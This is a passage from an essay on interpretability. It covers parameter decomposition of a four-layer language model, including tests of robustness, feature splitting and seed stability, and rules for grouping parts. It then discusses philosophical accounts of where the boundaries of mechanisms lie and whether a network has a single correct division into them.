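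This decomposition is parameter-faithful and uses only one part per text. It would pass the test perfectly if researchers always ablated all the unneeded parts together. But they could construct it without looking inside the network, and it would be useless on new text. It fails if some of the unneeded parts stay on, because they interfere with the output. One leftover part can also make any collection of parts add up to the right total, so the first condition does not limit the number of parts, although Braun and colleagues had earlier expected it to.

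A small example shows the interference. Suppose a matrix leaves every pair of numbers unchanged, and the data contains the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Each input could get its own rank-one matrix that reproduces it. On (1, 0), that input's matrix alone gives the right answer. If the matrix for (0.71, 0.71) is also active, it adds (0.5, 0.5), and the output becomes (1.5, 0.5). Using only the matrices for (1, 0) and (0, 1) avoids this, because each contributes nothing on the other's input. Reproducing (0.71, 0.71) then takes both matrices.

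The strict condition also changes which parts count as needed. If one part raises a score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Under VPD both parts count as needed on that input, whereas a method that removes all the unneeded parts together could treat both as unneeded.

If the condition holds, combining the parts needed for one text with the parts needed for another should also give the right output on both. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build an account of the whole network by combining explanations of single inputs this way.

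Nobody can test every selection of thousands of parts. SPD tries random selections, which can miss rare harmful combinations. VPD also trains against an adversary, which uses gradients to search for the settings of the unneeded subcomponents that damage the output most. Without this adversarial training, Bushnaq and colleagues could find settings that made the model worse than random.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that limiting subcomponents to rank one didn't make them simple enough. Two unrelated mechanisms can fit in one rank-one matrix, for example if one uses positive activations and the other negative ones. They therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of positions where a subcomponent matters. If a subcomponent matters at 1,000 positions, this penalty is 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970. Splitting it into two that matter at 500 positions each lowers the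 total to about 8,970. They report that a weak penalty tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles. How finely the method divides the weights therefore depends partly on the strength of the penalty, which the researcher chooses.

### A four-layer model in 9,972 pieces

The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert between tokens and internal signals. It was trained on the Pile, and VPD split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into subcomponents. VPD had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used only 9,972, counting those with an average importance above one in a million. At a typical position in the text, 205 were active, or 2.1% of those in use. The number in use varied widely by layer, with 3,709 in the first and 848 in the second.

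With all the subcomponents on, the model's loss was 2.72, almost the same as the original's 2.71. With only the active subcomponents on at each position, it was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The active subcomponents therefore give a usable summary of the computation but leave out much of what the model learned.

Robustness to the adversary depends on how long the search runs. The adversary could alter only what VPD had marked as unimportant. The table shows the divergence between the output probabilities of the original and altered models, where 0 means the probabilities are identical.

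| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the adversary has made the model far worse than this uniform one by changing only parts that supposedly don't matter. The decomposition therefore doesn't fully meet the third condition.

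Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness, but they argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. Suppose 100 unneeded subcomponents each change a score by 0.01, with half raising it and half lowering it, so that their effects cancel out. An adversary that removes only the 50 that lower the score changes it by 0.5, although the network wasn't meaningfully using any of them. In their tests, they therefore make the adversary use the same settings for a whole batch of texts, which makes such noise harder to exploit. They suggest judging robustness by the combinations that researchers would want to ablate. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much robustness is enough.

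Many subcomponents have a recognisable role. One in the second layer's key matrix is active on the word "it", and another is active on words such as "there" and "it" that often come before "is". Both interact with the same query subcomponent, which is active on forms of "to be", and Bushnaq and colleagues found that the two interactions do mostly the same job. So recognising each subcomponent's role does not settle whether there are one or two mechanisms.

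In the same layer, another query subcomponent and another key subcomponent interact strongly in several heads when two tokens are close together. Of the layer's query subcomponents, only this one sharply reduced attention to recent tokens when removed. Treating heads as the units would have turned up several heads that attend to recent tokens, while VPD finds one pair of subcomponents that those heads share.

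### Extra room without extra subcomponents

Feature splitting is a known problem with transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder is trained to imitate an MLP block using a large dictionary of units, only a few of which are active at a time. A transcoder with a bigger dictionary can have twelve units for individual months instead of one unit for the names of months, even if the model handles all the months in the same way. The number of units then depends more on the size of the dictionary than on anything in the model.

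If the model has one mechanism for all the months, VPD's third condition should make it less likely to split that mechanism into twelve narrow versions. Those versions would interfere with one another whenever the unneeded ones stayed on, like the matrices in the example above.

To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the main run's number of subcomponents. They counted a subcomponent as live if it was active at least once per million tokens. The number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs, with similar sparsity and accuracy. Transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 units used nearly all the units they had. (The count of 9,972 for the main run uses the other definition of "in use", so a change of definition alone can move the total by several thousand.)

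This is an advantage over methods whose total follows the number of clusters or atoms a researcher requests. But the test varied only the number of places available for subcomponents, and even the smallest run had about 19,000 places for fewer than 7,000 live subcomponents. The penalties on importance and frequency also affect how finely VPD divides the weights, and the test doesn't show whether the count would stay the same under different penalties.

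A second test measured how often units in a small decomposition had several close matches in a large one, as they should if the large one had split them. In the small transcoder, 57% of units had more than one match in the large transcoder, compared with 2.7% for VPD. However, a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and VPD subcomponents from different runs are often less similar than that, so the VPD figure may be low partly because some subcomponents had no match at all.

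### Different seeds, different subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues also repeated VPD with five random seeds, which change the decomposition's starting point but not the model. For each subcomponent in one run, they found the most similar one in another run and averaged the similarities. They compared the output directions u and the input directions v both separately and together.

| What they compared | Average best match | Before training |
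|---|---|---|
| VPD, output directions u | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD, input directions v | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD, whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Transcoders, usual loss | 0.81 | – |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 | – |

The figure of 0.28 looks worse than the other two partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their output directions times that of their input directions. Two subcomponents that match at 0.5 on both therefore have an overall similarity of only 0.25. All three figures are well above those for untrained subcomponents, but they are far too low to show that VPD finds the same set each time, even though the number of subcomponents it finds is stable. Transcoders with their usual loss have nearly the opposite problem, since different runs find similar units but the number of units grows with the size of the dictionary.

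Part of the difference comes from what each method has to reproduce. The usual transcoder loss compares each block's output with the original, which leaves little freedom. VPD only has to preserve the model's final output, and transcoders trained with the same goal agree about as poorly as VPD does.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, list several reasons why two runs might disagree. One run may not have finished converging, or may have found a different computation with the same output. The query and key directions may both have rotated in a way that preserves how they interact. Any of these would be a problem for a decomposition that is supposed to describe the original weights.

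Runs can also disagree for a harmless reason. Suppose the real mechanism is the matrix that leaves a pair of numbers unchanged, which has rank two. One run may split it into the matrices for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another into those for (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both pairs add up to the same matrix, yet the best match between a subcomponent from one run and a subcomponent from the other is only 0.5. Both runs recover the same mechanism but split it differently. If this is why they disagree, grouping the subcomponents correctly should remove most of the disagreement.

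Redundancy could also make runs differ, as it did for circuits. If either of two parts is enough for an answer, one run can mark the first as important and another the second. Even the strict third condition allows both choices, because the part marked as important always stays on. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small model to copy a token in two attention layers, either of which was enough, and the decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents. So the parts VPD marks as important may be enough to produce an output without being all the parts the network has for producing it.

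*Weights Read and Write Features* tries to reduce the freedom by tying every subcomponent to a feature in the model's activations and training the subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's own output. A language model then had to identify which of five texts did not activate a given subcomponent. It was right 62% of the time for a matrix from Gemma-2-2B and 57% for one from Qwen-3-8B. With VPD subcomponents it scored 20% and 22%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. VPD may work much worse on larger models, but these tests covered one matrix per model and were run by researchers proposing a competing method.

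Unlike VPD, their method doesn't test during training whether inactive subcomponents can be ablated in any combination. It fixes the average number of active subcomponents at 32 per position. Nothing in its training directly prevents feature splitting, so although its subcomponents may be easier to read, they are weaker evidence about how many mechanisms a matrix contains.

### The same prompts in 77 pieces or 1,708

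Vigouroux and Sharkey developed a version of the method that decomposes only the part of each weight matrix needed for a chosen set of inputs and leaves the rest in one large catch-all part. On the chosen inputs, weakening the catch-all part by any amount must preserve the output. On other text, that part stays on. The researcher chooses the inputs but doesn't have to name a behaviour or a metric.

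They applied it to the same four-layer model with just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". Runs with two different random seeds gave similar subcomponents, particularly in their input directions. Narrowing the data thus seems to make the result more reproducible, although two runs also have fewer ways to differ when the target is this small.

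They also decomposed the model on each prompt separately. Of the 77 subcomponents found with both prompts, 18 had a strong match only in the "numpy" run, 19 only in the "pandas" run, 32 in both and 8 in neither. The two completions share many parts, but each also has some of its own, so by the shared-parameters criterion they are neither one mechanism nor two separate ones.

The same prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents in the full VPD decomposition, about 22 times as many. One reason is that subcomponents from different mechanisms can merge if they are always active together, in constant proportions, on the chosen inputs. Many mechanisms that are active together on two short prompts are active separately in ordinary text. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore advise choosing data that separates the mechanisms at the desired level of detail. This helps someone with a purpose in mind, but it makes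 the level of detail depend on the dataset, as it does in the ordinary search for circuits.

Coarse subcomponents can still correspond to something real. In a larger model with 12 layers, Vigouroux and Sharkey picked two pairs of subcomponents, each with one specific to "numpy" and one to "pandas", and swapped the output directions within each pair. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", with almost no change on other text. Training had never optimised for this swap, so its success is better evidence that the subcomponents are real than accurate reconstruction is. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorised phrases are an easy case.

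They found 1,638 subcomponents when they chose CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. One of these was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Someone who started from the task of predicting indentation might have expected one mechanism for both languages. Many other subcomponents were also active on text outside CSS, so ablating all 1,638 would have damaged much more than the model's ability to write CSS.

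### When two subcomponents become one component

Because a mechanism can involve several subcomponents, VPD needs a rule for grouping them into components. Bushnaq and colleagues use description length, on the principle that the best grouping gives the shortest description of what the model uses:

cost = sum over components of s × (log₂ k + α × r)

Here s is the number of positions at which the model needs the component, r is the number of subcomponents in it, and k is the total number of components. Naming one of k components takes log₂ k bits, and α sets the weight given to describing its contents. Merging two subcomponents saves bits when the model needs both, because one name then covers them, but it adds bits when the model needs only one, because the description has to include the other.

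Suppose the model needs each of two subcomponents at s positions, and let co be the chance that it needs one given that it needs the other. Kept apart, they cost 2s(log₂ k + α). Once merged, they form a component that the model needs whenever it needs either one, which is at s(2 − co) positions. Its cost is s(2 − co)(log₂ k + 2α), if we ignore the tiny change in k. Merging is cheaper when

α < [co / (1 − co)] × log₂(k) / 2

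This is the approximate condition that Bushnaq and colleagues give. It holds only if the merged count is the number of positions where the model needs either subcomponent. Their merge formula instead defines it as the number where the model needs both. This appears to be a slip, because every pair would then merge, and because they say elsewhere that a component is needed whenever any of its subcomponents is.

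With k = 9,972, half of log₂ k is about 6.64. The middle column of this table follows from the approximate condition:

| α | co must be above | With the saving from a smaller k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

At α = 1, two subcomponents merge even if the model usually needs one without the other, while at α = 100 they merge only if it almost always needs them together. The network's behaviour is the same whichever α is used, so the measurements alone can't determine which pairs count as one mechanism.

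The right-hand column includes a saving that the approximation leaves out. Every merge reduces k by one, which slightly shortens the names of all the other components and saves about 1.44 times the average s over the whole dataset. For two subcomponents of average frequency, this saving hardly matters at α = 100 but lowers the threshold from 0.13 to 0.04 at α = 1. When α is below about 0.72, it favours merging two such subcomponents even if they are never needed together.

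The effect is larger for rare subcomponents, because merging them saves just as many bits on names but lengthens the descriptions less. The model needs an average subcomponent at about 2% of positions. If it needs each of two subcomponents at only 0.1% of positions, and never both at once, merging them at α = 10 adds about 0.02 bits per position to the descriptions but saves about 0.03 on names. The rule would then merge them even if they have nothing to do with each other.

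Nested subcomponents can have the opposite problem. Suppose the model needs A at an average number of positions and B at a tenth of those positions. By the same approximation, they merge only if α is below about 1.5. At α = 10 they remain separate, although the model never needs B without A. This may be the right result if A is a general mechanism and B a specialised addition, but the list of components won't show that the two are related.

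The rule also puts each subcomponent in exactly one component. If two mechanisms share a subcomponent, the rule must assign it to one of them, leave it on its own, or merge both mechanisms into one component. Parameter decomposition lets different inputs use the same subcomponents, but this last step does not let the resulting components share them.

The rule also has difficulty with mechanisms that work across several positions, because it counts only how often two subcomponents are both necessary at the same position. Bushnaq and colleagues note that this may never happen for the query and key subcomponents of an induction head. In the tiny copying model of Christensen and Smith, the first key and value subcomponents are active mainly at the earlier marker token, the first query and second key subcomponents mainly at the token to be copied, and the second query subcomponent at the final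 position. The rule would probably split this two-step mechanism into three components.

A further complication is that VPD groups subcomponents only after testing whether removing individual ones changes the output. If two subcomponents cancel each other on some input, both count as important there, even though the component that contains both could be removed without changing the output. Whether a part is needed can therefore depend on where its boundary is drawn. Bushnaq and colleagues say their current test may be too strict for this reason, and suggest grouping the subcomponents during training instead.

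If grouping reassembled mechanisms that different runs had split differently, components should match across seeds much better than subcomponents do. The average best match is only slightly higher for components, at 0.32 compared with 0.28 for subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the grouping because most subcomponents were interpretable without it. The components could therefore match poorly because the subcomponents were grouped badly, or because the runs found substantially different parts. Measuring the match at several values of α would help distinguish these explanations.

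## Whether a network has one correct division into mechanisms

Two runs of a method can divide the same network differently without either being wrong, unless the network has only one correct division. Philosophers of science have argued about similar questions for decades, mostly with examples from biology, including what makes something one mechanism and whether scientists discover the boundaries between mechanisms or choose where to draw them.

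### Mechanisms for something

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting state to a final one. When one neuron signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that cross a gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing and binding are activities.

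On this account, where a mechanism starts and finishes helps to determine which mechanism it is. Machamer and colleagues call the finish "a privileged endpoint". It may be a product that scientists set out to understand, or the last stage of what they regard as a single process. The chemistry continues after that point, so scientists need a reason to stop there. Mechanisms can also be parts of larger mechanisms. The opening of a sodium channel is part of the mechanism that changes a cell's voltage, which is part of the mechanism for signalling between neurons. The lowest level described depends on the field, and molecular biologists seldom go down to quantum physics.

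Glennan (1996), in *Mechanisms and the Nature of Causation*, defines a mechanism as a complex system that produces a certain behaviour through the interaction of its parts, so a mechanism is always a mechanism for some behaviour. Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, explains that a mechanism's boundaries therefore depend on the behaviour. A cell does many things at once, and the mechanism for any one of them includes only the parts relevant to it. It can also include things outside the cell. For example, the mechanism for muscle contraction includes signalling molecules outside the membrane of the muscle fibre, so the membrane is the boundary of the fibre but not of the mechanism. Similarly, a mechanism in a neural network may use part of one attention head or parts of several.

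### A test for which parts belong

Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) offers a test of relevance. As Kaiser summarises it, a component must be part of the system, changing what the component does must change the system's behaviour, and changing the system's behaviour must change what the component does. Stopping someone's heart would stop them from doing a sum, but starting a sum hardly affects the heart, so the heart is a background condition and not part of the mechanism for arithmetic.

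The attribution score that circuit researchers use combines much the same two requirements. A connection gets a score only if changing the prompt changes the signal it carries and changing that signal affects the loss.

Background conditions are harder to exclude without a second prompt for comparison. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how their four-layer model completes "< u , v" with a closing angle bracket, which it gives a probability of 0.547. When they removed all but one of the attention output subcomponents they had traced in the last layer, the probability fell only to 0.498. Removing the remaining one practically destroyed the prediction. They suspect this subcomponent just keeps the model's internal signals at their usual size. If so, its activity should be about the same whether or not a bracket is open, and Craver's test would exclude it from the mechanism for closing brackets,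 while a method that tests only whether the model needs it would include it.

Kaiser reports objections that the test detects only ordinary causation, and that its experiments don't fit the theory of intervention on which Craver relies. Applying the test to networks raises a related difficulty, because researchers can't change a model's behaviour directly. They change the prompt, which affects both the component and the answer, so the component's response to the prompt may have little to do with the answer.

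### Lumping and splitting diseases

Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, considered whether mechanisms could settle how scientists should classify things. His target was the theory that members of a natural kind share a cluster of properties because some mechanism holds the cluster together. The theory suggests a rule, which Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, illustrate with mental disorders. Under this rule, psychiatrists should split schizophrenia into two disorders if it turns out to have two kinds of mechanism, and lump major and minor depression together if they turn out to have the same mechanism.

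The rule fails when a disease involves more than one mechanism. People can catch HIV through sex or a shared needle, for instance, but the virus then damages the immune system in much the same way. Grouping cases by how people caught the virus gives several kinds, while grouping them by its effects on the body gives one. Late-stage syphilis has the opposite pattern, because the same infection can damage the heart in one patient and the brain in another. Someone trying to prevent infections and someone treating the damage would have good reasons to group the same patients differently.

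We face the same choice with neural networks. The shared-data criterion groups abilities by how they arose in training, while the shared-computation and shared-parameter criteria group them by how they work now in the trained weights. Wang and Murfet's bracket models resemble the syphilis case, because some models learned a counting rule and others an ordering rule from the same training data.

Craver also argued that nothing in nature determines how much detail to include when deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type. Machamer and colleagues give the example of how protein is made. In most organisms, cells copy DNA into RNA and use the RNA to make protein. Some viruses start from RNA, and others turn RNA into DNA and back again before making protein. Described in this much detail, these are three mechanisms, but under a vaguer description, such as "genetic material determines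 the protein", they are one.

Craver concluded that convention is "partly but ineliminably" involved in deciding which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and another begins. Its role is only partial because the causes of a disease, for example, do not depend on which grouping a doctor prefers.

Even a clean experimental separation doesn't always justify a split. In *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, Craver (2004) discusses H.M., a patient who had his hippocampus removed on both sides. Afterwards he could still learn new physical skills, but he couldn't form lasting memories of new events. Results like this led neuroscientists to split memory into procedural memory, for skills, and declarative memory, for facts and events. Craver compares this case with a similar-looking argument that the self is an illusion, and holds that only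 one of the two arguments justifies a split.

The same caution applies to ablations. Switching off Arora and colleagues' group of neurons for capitals had a different effect from switching off their group for Dallas, but the two groups could still be two steps of a single mechanism for naming capitals.

Onishi and Serpico criticise two proposals that try to account for natural kinds without mechanisms in this strict sense. Khalidi identifies natural kinds with highly connected points in a network of causes. Onishi and Serpico reply that this raises the same difficulties and also requires choosing how to draw the causal graph. Circuit researchers face this choice when they decide whether to treat heads or neurons as the parts. Slater requires only that a kind's properties reliably occur together, for whatever reason. Onishi and Serpico think this is too little to explain why some scientific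 predictions are justified. They conclude that human interests will remain part of any satisfactory account.

### Boundaries in the computation itself

None of these philosophical works is about neural networks, and interpretability researchers could hold that networks are a simpler case, in which the boundaries exist in the trained network and a good enough method would find them. Michaud and colleagues' hypothesis that a network has a definite list of quanta implies this view.

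Bushnaq and colleagues also write as if much of the answer lies in the network. Any combination of their subcomponents is a set of weights the original architecture could have had, whereas a transcoder replaces a layer with a wider one that may be able to compute things the original layer could not. They argue that researchers who use parameter decomposition therefore don't have to guess the form of the computation beforehand. But staying within the original architecture doesn't determine where to divide the network. In a footnote, they say one would first have to accept philosophically that "ground truth" mechanisms exist in networks other than toy models.

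One possible sign of a real boundary is that parts interact more strongly with each other than with their surroundings, as the atoms in a molecule do. Kaiser objects that interaction strengths are hard to compare, that someone has to choose how strong is strong enough, and that the criterion counts background conditions as parts of a mechanism. For example, the subcomponent that seems to keep signals at their usual size strongly affects many later parts, so by this criterion it would belong to a great many mechanisms.

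Agreement between methods that rely on different arbitrary choices would be better evidence. If they all found the same boundaries, that would be hard to explain unless the boundaries were really in the network. So far, the agreement is limited. For instance, VPD finds about the same number of subcomponents when given capacity for more, but the subcomponents it finds differ from one random seed to the next.

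Kaiser describes the opposite view, defended by Bechtel in 2015, that scientists impose the boundaries of mechanisms and that mechanisms with definite limits do not exist in nature. A realist can object that the world would then consist of loose entities and activities, which seems implausible. The objection is weaker for a neural network because we can list all its weights and operations. Someone could deny that the network contains any larger units and still calculate every output from that list, though the calculation would explain very little.

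### Eight parts or sixty-four

Kaiser also sets out a compromise, which she attributes to Glennan. Scientists' interests affect which phenomenon they choose to study, but once they have specified it precisely enough, the boundary of its mechanism is a matter of fact.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, raises a problem for accounts of this kind. She argues that many accurate models can fit one phenomenon, and that philosophers of mechanism have not said clearly enough which parts and level of detail a good explanation should use. The tiny XOR networks are a clear case, because thousands of explanations passed the tests even though the networks' behaviour was fully specified and Méloux and colleagues could inspect every weight.

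This suggests that a network may have many equally faithful divisions. Bushnaq and colleagues come close to this view when they explain why their method needs a separate simplicity condition. They describe a designed network with 64 small circuits, only one active at a time. The circuits fall into eight groups of eight, and those within a group all start from the same neurons or all end at the same neurons. The sum of the eight circuits in a group is therefore again a rank-one matrix, so one can describe the same weights as 64 parts or as eight.

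Both descriptions add up to the original weights, and in both the network needs one part at a time. VPD's penalty on the number of important parts is the same for both, so it gives no reason to prefer 64. The extra penalty on parts that matter often does give a reason. Suppose the network needs each circuit at 1,000 positions in the data:

| Description | Positions per part | Penalty on the number of important parts | Extra penalty on frequent parts |
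|---|---|---|---|
| Eight parts | 8,000 | 64,000 | about 830,000 |
| 64 parts | 1,000 | 64,000 | about 638,000 |

The second penalty selects the 64 circuits that the designer built. This is sensible, because a part that contains eight unrelated circuits is harder to understand. But Bushnaq and colleagues say that they are not confident this penalty is the best choice, and that nobody has a principled, general measure of how simple a part's computation is. A trained network also has no designer's plan to check the answer against.

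Even if a network has many correct divisions, not every division is correct. For example, the lookup table with a separate part for every text is not a faithful division. Some of the remaining disagreements are only about notation, as when two runs split the same rank-two matrix along different directions. The choice between eight parts and 64 is harder to dismiss as notation, because it changes whether two inputs use the same part.

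### Dividing a network for a purpose

If several divisions are equally faithful, researchers could choose the one that suits their purpose, as a doctor might with HIV. Bushnaq and colleagues take a limited version of this view when they suggest judging robustness by the ablations researchers would want to perform.

Their bracket example shows how much the purpose can matter. With everything else switched off, they needed only 14 subcomponents to predict the closing bracket, but this set failed completely when an adversary could partly switch on the others. For a closely related prediction, a closing bracket straight after "< u", the set that had to withstand an adversary contained 162 subcomponents.

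The small set is still useful to someone who wants to stop the model from closing angle brackets. Removing one of its subcomponents from the original model lowers the probability from 0.547 to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. But the set leaves out too much for someone who wants to combine explanations of many prompts into an account of the whole model.

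Editing can require even less. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that are mainly active on the first character of an emoticon. They changed the output direction of just one, which made the model strongly favour completing emoticons as a surprised face. A description of how the model handles emoticons would presumably include all six.

They compared this edit with a standard method that trains a small set of additional weights on examples. With 947 examples, the trained weights changed the emoticons with fewer side effects than the manual edit, both in the nearby text and elsewhere. With ten examples, the trained weights did better only in the nearby text. Researchers who only want to change a behaviour may therefore not need to divide the network into mechanisms. A successful edit is also weak evidence that the division behind it is right.

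Once researchers have said what they want to predict, they can measure which division predicts it best, as with the six tokens, so choosing by purpose doesn't make the result a matter of taste. But people often search without a chosen behaviour because they don't yet know what will matter. As a partial solution, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest training a decomposition that can give short, rough descriptions or longer, more accurate ones as required. This would let people with different purposes share one set of parts, but it wouldn't help if they needed to group those parts differently, as with prevention and treatment.

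### The training text as the behaviour

Glennan's definition suggests a more basic objection to searching without a task. If every mechanism is a mechanism for some behaviour, without a behaviour there is nothing to divide into mechanisms. Glennan and Craver support the premise for mechanisms in general, but they did not draw this conclusion about neural networks.

The objection doesn't show that researchers must choose the behaviour first. According to Kaiser, philosophers of mechanism agree that discoveries about a mechanism can lead scientists to redescribe the phenomenon, as happened with memory. Similarly, a researcher can find a subcomponent first and work out later that it handles indentation in CSS. Any part that affects the output also has a behaviour in a minimal sense, namely the list of inputs for which it changes the output and the change it makes for each. There are a vast number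 of such lists, so researchers still need a reason to treat some of them as the behaviour of one mechanism.

One reply is that a language model does have an overall behaviour, which is predicting the text it was trained on. Methods that don't start from a task already rely on this behaviour. VPD must preserve the model's output on text from the Pile, and Michaud and colleagues compute their gradients from the loss on such text.

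The reply has some philosophical support. Onishi and Serpico quote Craver's argument that, without purposes or goals in nature, "there is no principle for dividing the organism into working parts". A network has something like a goal, because its developers chose a loss and training adjusted the weights to reduce it. This is a reason to explain the model's predictions rather than, say, the heat its chips produce.

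If the behaviour is predicting all the text, every part of the network that helps is relevant, and nothing yet separates copying a word from closing a bracket. That is a reason to treat the whole network as one mechanism. To get smaller mechanisms, researchers have to break the behaviour into smaller ones. VPD does this by trying to preserve the output at every position and looking for parts that many positions share. How finely it divides the parts then depends on the penalties, as in the choice between eight and 64.

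The units can also change when the text changes, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose a researcher counts two parts of a model as one mechanism if the model needs both in at least 95% of the cases where it needs either. One part, E, detects the end of a sentence, and another, K, capitalises the next word. In edited prose the model always needs both together, so they count as one mechanism. In chat messages it needs E at the end of every sentence but K only half the time, because many people don't capitalise the next word, so E and K count as two mechanisms.

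| Share of sentence endings from chat | Cases of E that also need K | Mechanisms counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | one |
| 5% | 97.5% | one |
| 20% | 90% | two |

The researcher could instead treat two parts as separate mechanisms if the model ever uses one without the other. The proportions of different kinds of text would then no longer matter, but a single chat message would be enough to split one mechanism into two. If the researcher also includes text that nobody would write, such as random strings, many more parts may be counted as separate for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned.

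Here only the text used for the analysis changes, whereas in Minniti and colleagues' parity experiments the training data changed and the weights could change with it. Vigouroux and Sharkey show the effect in a real model, where the same two prompts involved far fewer subcomponents when they were the only data used for the analysis.

A realist of the kind Kaiser describes can accept all this. Predicting edited prose and predicting a mixture of prose and chat are different phenomena, so it's no surprise that they have different mechanisms, and both sets can be real. But then nobody can say how many mechanisms a model has without specifying a body of text. Researchers also can't assume that the units they found will still be right when the model is given new text, which is often when they most want to predict what it will do.

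The training text is a reasonable default because it shaped the weights. But many models are trained in several stages, for example on general text and then on instructions and responses, and each stage has its own data. Rosser's atoms describe only what the later stage changed. Researchers could instead use the text that people send to the model, but its mix of topics and styles shifts over time, which could change the number of mechanisms they count.
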